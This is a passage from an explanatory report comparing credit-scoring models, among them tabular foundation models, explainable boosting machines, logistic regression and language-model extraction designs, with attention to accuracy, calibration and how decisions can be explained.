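TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, usually by a small margin. In a statistical comparison, it had a 57% probability of being better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability of being practically equivalent. Its advantage was larger when there were few observations or defaults were rare. Those tests used cut-down versions of large portfolios, so the results may differ for a lender whose portfolio is naturally small.

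The gap to logistic regression could matter a lot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the scores of defaulters and good borrowers form bell curves of equal width. A lender that approves 560 of the 800 good borrowers would also approve about 78 future defaulters if its model has an AUC of 0.715, 67 if the AUC is 0.750 and 62 if it is 0.764.

But plain logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models. The benchmark included no generalised additive model, which replaces each straight-line effect with a curve:

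$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the default probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of column $j$. As with a scorecard, the lender can calculate the Shapley values from these contributions and their averages over the reference group, without sampling.

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) tested such a model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), on LendingClub data. An EBM learns each curve by fitting many small trees to one column at a time. The researchers trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. With all 87 features, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. In the bell-curve example, each model would approve between 91 and 94 future defaulters. The researchers did not tune the models extensively, and the result comes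 from one lending platform.

They then ranked the features by XGBoost's SHAP values and found no substantial improvement from adding features beyond the top ten. Post-hoc attribution can thus help a lender choose the features for a model that doesn't need post-hoc explanation.

An EBM can also include interactions between pairs of features. Adding up to nine pairs improved one accuracy measure by at most 0.4%. One interaction seemed to make small loans to high earners riskier than large loans to low earners, which Schwartz and colleagues say contradicts basic financial reasoning. The interaction only corrects the separate curves for loan amount and income, so the model's overall risk estimate could still be sensible. But a lender would find the correction hard to explain, and on these data could leave it out with almost no loss on that accuracy measure.

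How much a more complex model helps depends on the dataset. In *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public default data, logistic regression and boosted trees performed similarly with fewer than 300 known outcomes for training. On one larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the trees reached 0.800 and logistic regression 0.697 when the models scored loans as they arrived. On data from the lending platform Prosper, both reached 0.742.

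A better ranking is useful only if it also changes decisions. Pratama and Tseng combined several models into an ensemble that improved the ranking, but this reduced the cost of misclassified loans by less than 2% at their cut-off. A lender should therefore compare a complex model with an EBM or a good scorecard on its own later loans, at its own cut-off, and count the defaults and approvals that differ.

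### Language models on tables of applicant data

When a credit application is already a table, there is less reason to use a language model than boosted trees. In the earlier comparison by AlMarri and colleagues, LightGBM scored 0.73 and the best language model scored 0.67, but the language models were small and dated from 2024.

Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave a language model a few examples of credit card customers. It got an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. Adding a trained classifier's predicted probability to the prompt raised the language model's AUC to 0.78, but a lender using that design would have two models to explain. The combination caught more defaulters than the random forest did, although a lender could also catch more defaulters by lowering the forest's cut-off.

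In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model told to act as the borrower scored 0.505, barely better than guessing, while XGBoost scored 0.643. *LendNova* (2026) describes a language model built for credit that, after six versions, had an AUC 3.63% below an industry baseline. It isn't clear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Better reasoning can't add information that a table's columns lack, so it is more likely to help with documents.

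### Wider access to credit

A common defence of complex models, that they let lenders approve people whom a simple scorecard would refuse, is mainly an argument for using more information. Baesens and colleagues point to research on phone records, text and other alternative data, which may help lenders assess people with little credit history. Slope's gain in approvals, for example, came from better inputs to its default model.

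An interpretable model can also use some kinds of history. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) fits a logistic regression to daily account data, treating each customer's record as a curve over time. The model's AUC was 0.900, significantly higher than standard logistic regression's 0.890 and not significantly different from XGBoost's 0.894. A version that used only month-end values got 0.892, so most of the gain came from activity within each month. A daily curve is much simpler than the thousands of mixed events that PRAGMA processes, and a transformer may still be the better choice for that kind of data.

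There is a more direct case for using tabular foundation models for new loan products, because they need data on fewer past borrowers. However, TabPFN-3 underpredicted the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost unbiased. If a lender kept its cut-off at 20% risk, this bias would raise approvals without making the lender any better at identifying good borrowers. The lender should recalibrate the probabilities before counting extra approvals as wider access.

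### Transparent models with opaque inputs

A model with a simple formula can still be hard to explain if its inputs come from opaque models. In the experiments by Schwartz and colleagues, the borrower's FICO score ranked first for logistic regression and XGBoost and second for the EBM. The EBM's curve shows exactly how the FICO score changed the risk estimate, but not why the borrower's score was low, because another company's model produced it. LendingClub's loan grades, discussed earlier, are opaque in the same way.

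A lender can replace such an input with the facts behind it, like missed payments and card balances, and check how much accuracy the model loses. Any input that a language model writes raises the same problem.

### Extracting facts for a scorecard

A lender can use a language model and keep the decision readable by having the model extract named facts from documents and pass them to a scorecard. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) does something similar with clinical notes, where the language model also helps choose which facts to extract.

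Consider an invented loan file dated 10 April 2026. A card statement lists a balance of $4,350 and a limit of $5,000. In a letter, the applicant writes that they have been in their job since June 2021, earn $3,900 a month and pay $975 a month towards debts. They also mention missing card payments on 28 March and 28 April 2025 while recovering from surgery. The language model extracts four facts, and the lender approves anyone with at least 90 points:

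| Fact | Extracted value | Points | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 87% | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Missed payments in the last 12 months | 2 | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Time in current job | 4 years 10 months | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 25% | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Total | | 75 | 94 | 19 |

The scorecard step is exact. The shortfalls are Shapley values that add up to the 19-point gap and would be the same on every run. The lender refuses the loan and gives missed payments as the main reason.

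But the extracted count of two is wrong, because the payment missed on 28 March 2025 was more than 12 months old. The correct count is one, which earns 25 points instead of 5 and brings the total to 95, so the lender should have approved the loan. No test of the attribution would reveal this mistake, because the scorecard did use a count of two.

The lender can reduce such errors by having the language model return each date with the sentence it came from and having an ordinary program do the counting. The lender can also show applicants the extracted facts before deciding. Participants in the British experiment described earlier were good at spotting incorrect data, so applicants may be too.

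The lender still has to measure the extraction error rate against files that people have read. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries for a criminal-justice score with more than 130 inputs, more than half of the forms contain an error. If extraction errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, 4% of files with four extracted facts and 18% of files with 20 would contain at least one error. Checking 300 values without finding a mistake would support an error rate below about 1%. Some errors are harmless. For example, an applicant whose 87% utilisation was read as 85% would probably get the same points.

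This design also depends on which facts the lender requests. A person can check a date or a balance against the file. A field such as "applicant seems reliable" would move the credit judgement into the language model, where grammatical errors or a name could influence it, and the judgement would then appear in the scorecard as a fact. Information without a field, such as the surgery in this file, has no effect on the score.

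### Logistic regression on a language model's output

A second design trains a simple model on the numbers a language model computes from a text. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) describes work at the Bank of England that used this design with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Buckmann and Hill put each sentence into a prompt with a question, took the 4,096 numbers in the network's last layer before it generated an answer, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

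With 100 training examples, the method averaged 80% accuracy across 17 sentence-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news. GPT-4 averaged 77%, and Llama's own answers averaged 62%. A variant that used only the scores of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", was less accurate. None of the tasks involved credit decisions, and both language models are now old.

Like the embeddings discussed earlier, the 4,096 inputs have no names, so the lender cannot use their coefficients to state a reason for a decision. To explain a classification, Buckmann and Hill delete one word at a time, rerun the language model and measure how far the result moves from the boundary between classes. This method is post-hoc and has the problems of single-word deletion described earlier. The variant based on answer scores has clearly labelled inputs, but its regression explains only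 how the lender adjusts the model's answer, not how the model reached it.

If the lender instead asks several factual questions about a document and fits the regression to the answers, the inputs have useful names. This approach is close to the scorecard design, and the lender has to check the answers in the same way.

### Models trained to output their own attributions

ShapPFN, a small tabular foundation model, returns a prediction and its attributions together. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, designed it to compute

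$$f(x)=\text{base}+\sum_j\phi_j(x).$$

This resembles the EBM's formula, but each $\phi_j$ depends on the whole application, not just on column $j$. As with relevance propagation, the attributions can add up to the prediction and still be wrong.

The model must be trained to split its output into a base and column attributions in a meaningful way. During pre-training, the program replaces some columns with values from other rows and records the model's average output. It then penalises the model if the base plus the attributions of the remaining columns doesn't match that average. On 14 datasets with few columns, the resulting attributions accounted for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's values, compared with 18% without the penalty. An explanation took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

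ShapPFN's speed comes with some loss of accuracy. On a general benchmark, its average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a similar small model without attributions but below TabPFN v2's 0.872. On the credit benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN v2 scored 0.740, less than CatBoost. A lender that chose a foundation model for its accuracy might lose that advantage by switching to ShapPFN, and should also test an EBM.

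Sena and Azevedo pre-trained ShapPFN on tables with only two to five input columns. It got an AUC of 0.822 on a set of German credit applications, but they did not check its attributions on those data against KernelSHAP, which takes too long with that many columns. The attributions are learned estimates of Shapley values, and the transformer that produces them is as hard to interpret as any other. Before using them in notices, a lender would need to compare them with a slower, more precise calculation for a sample of refused applicants.
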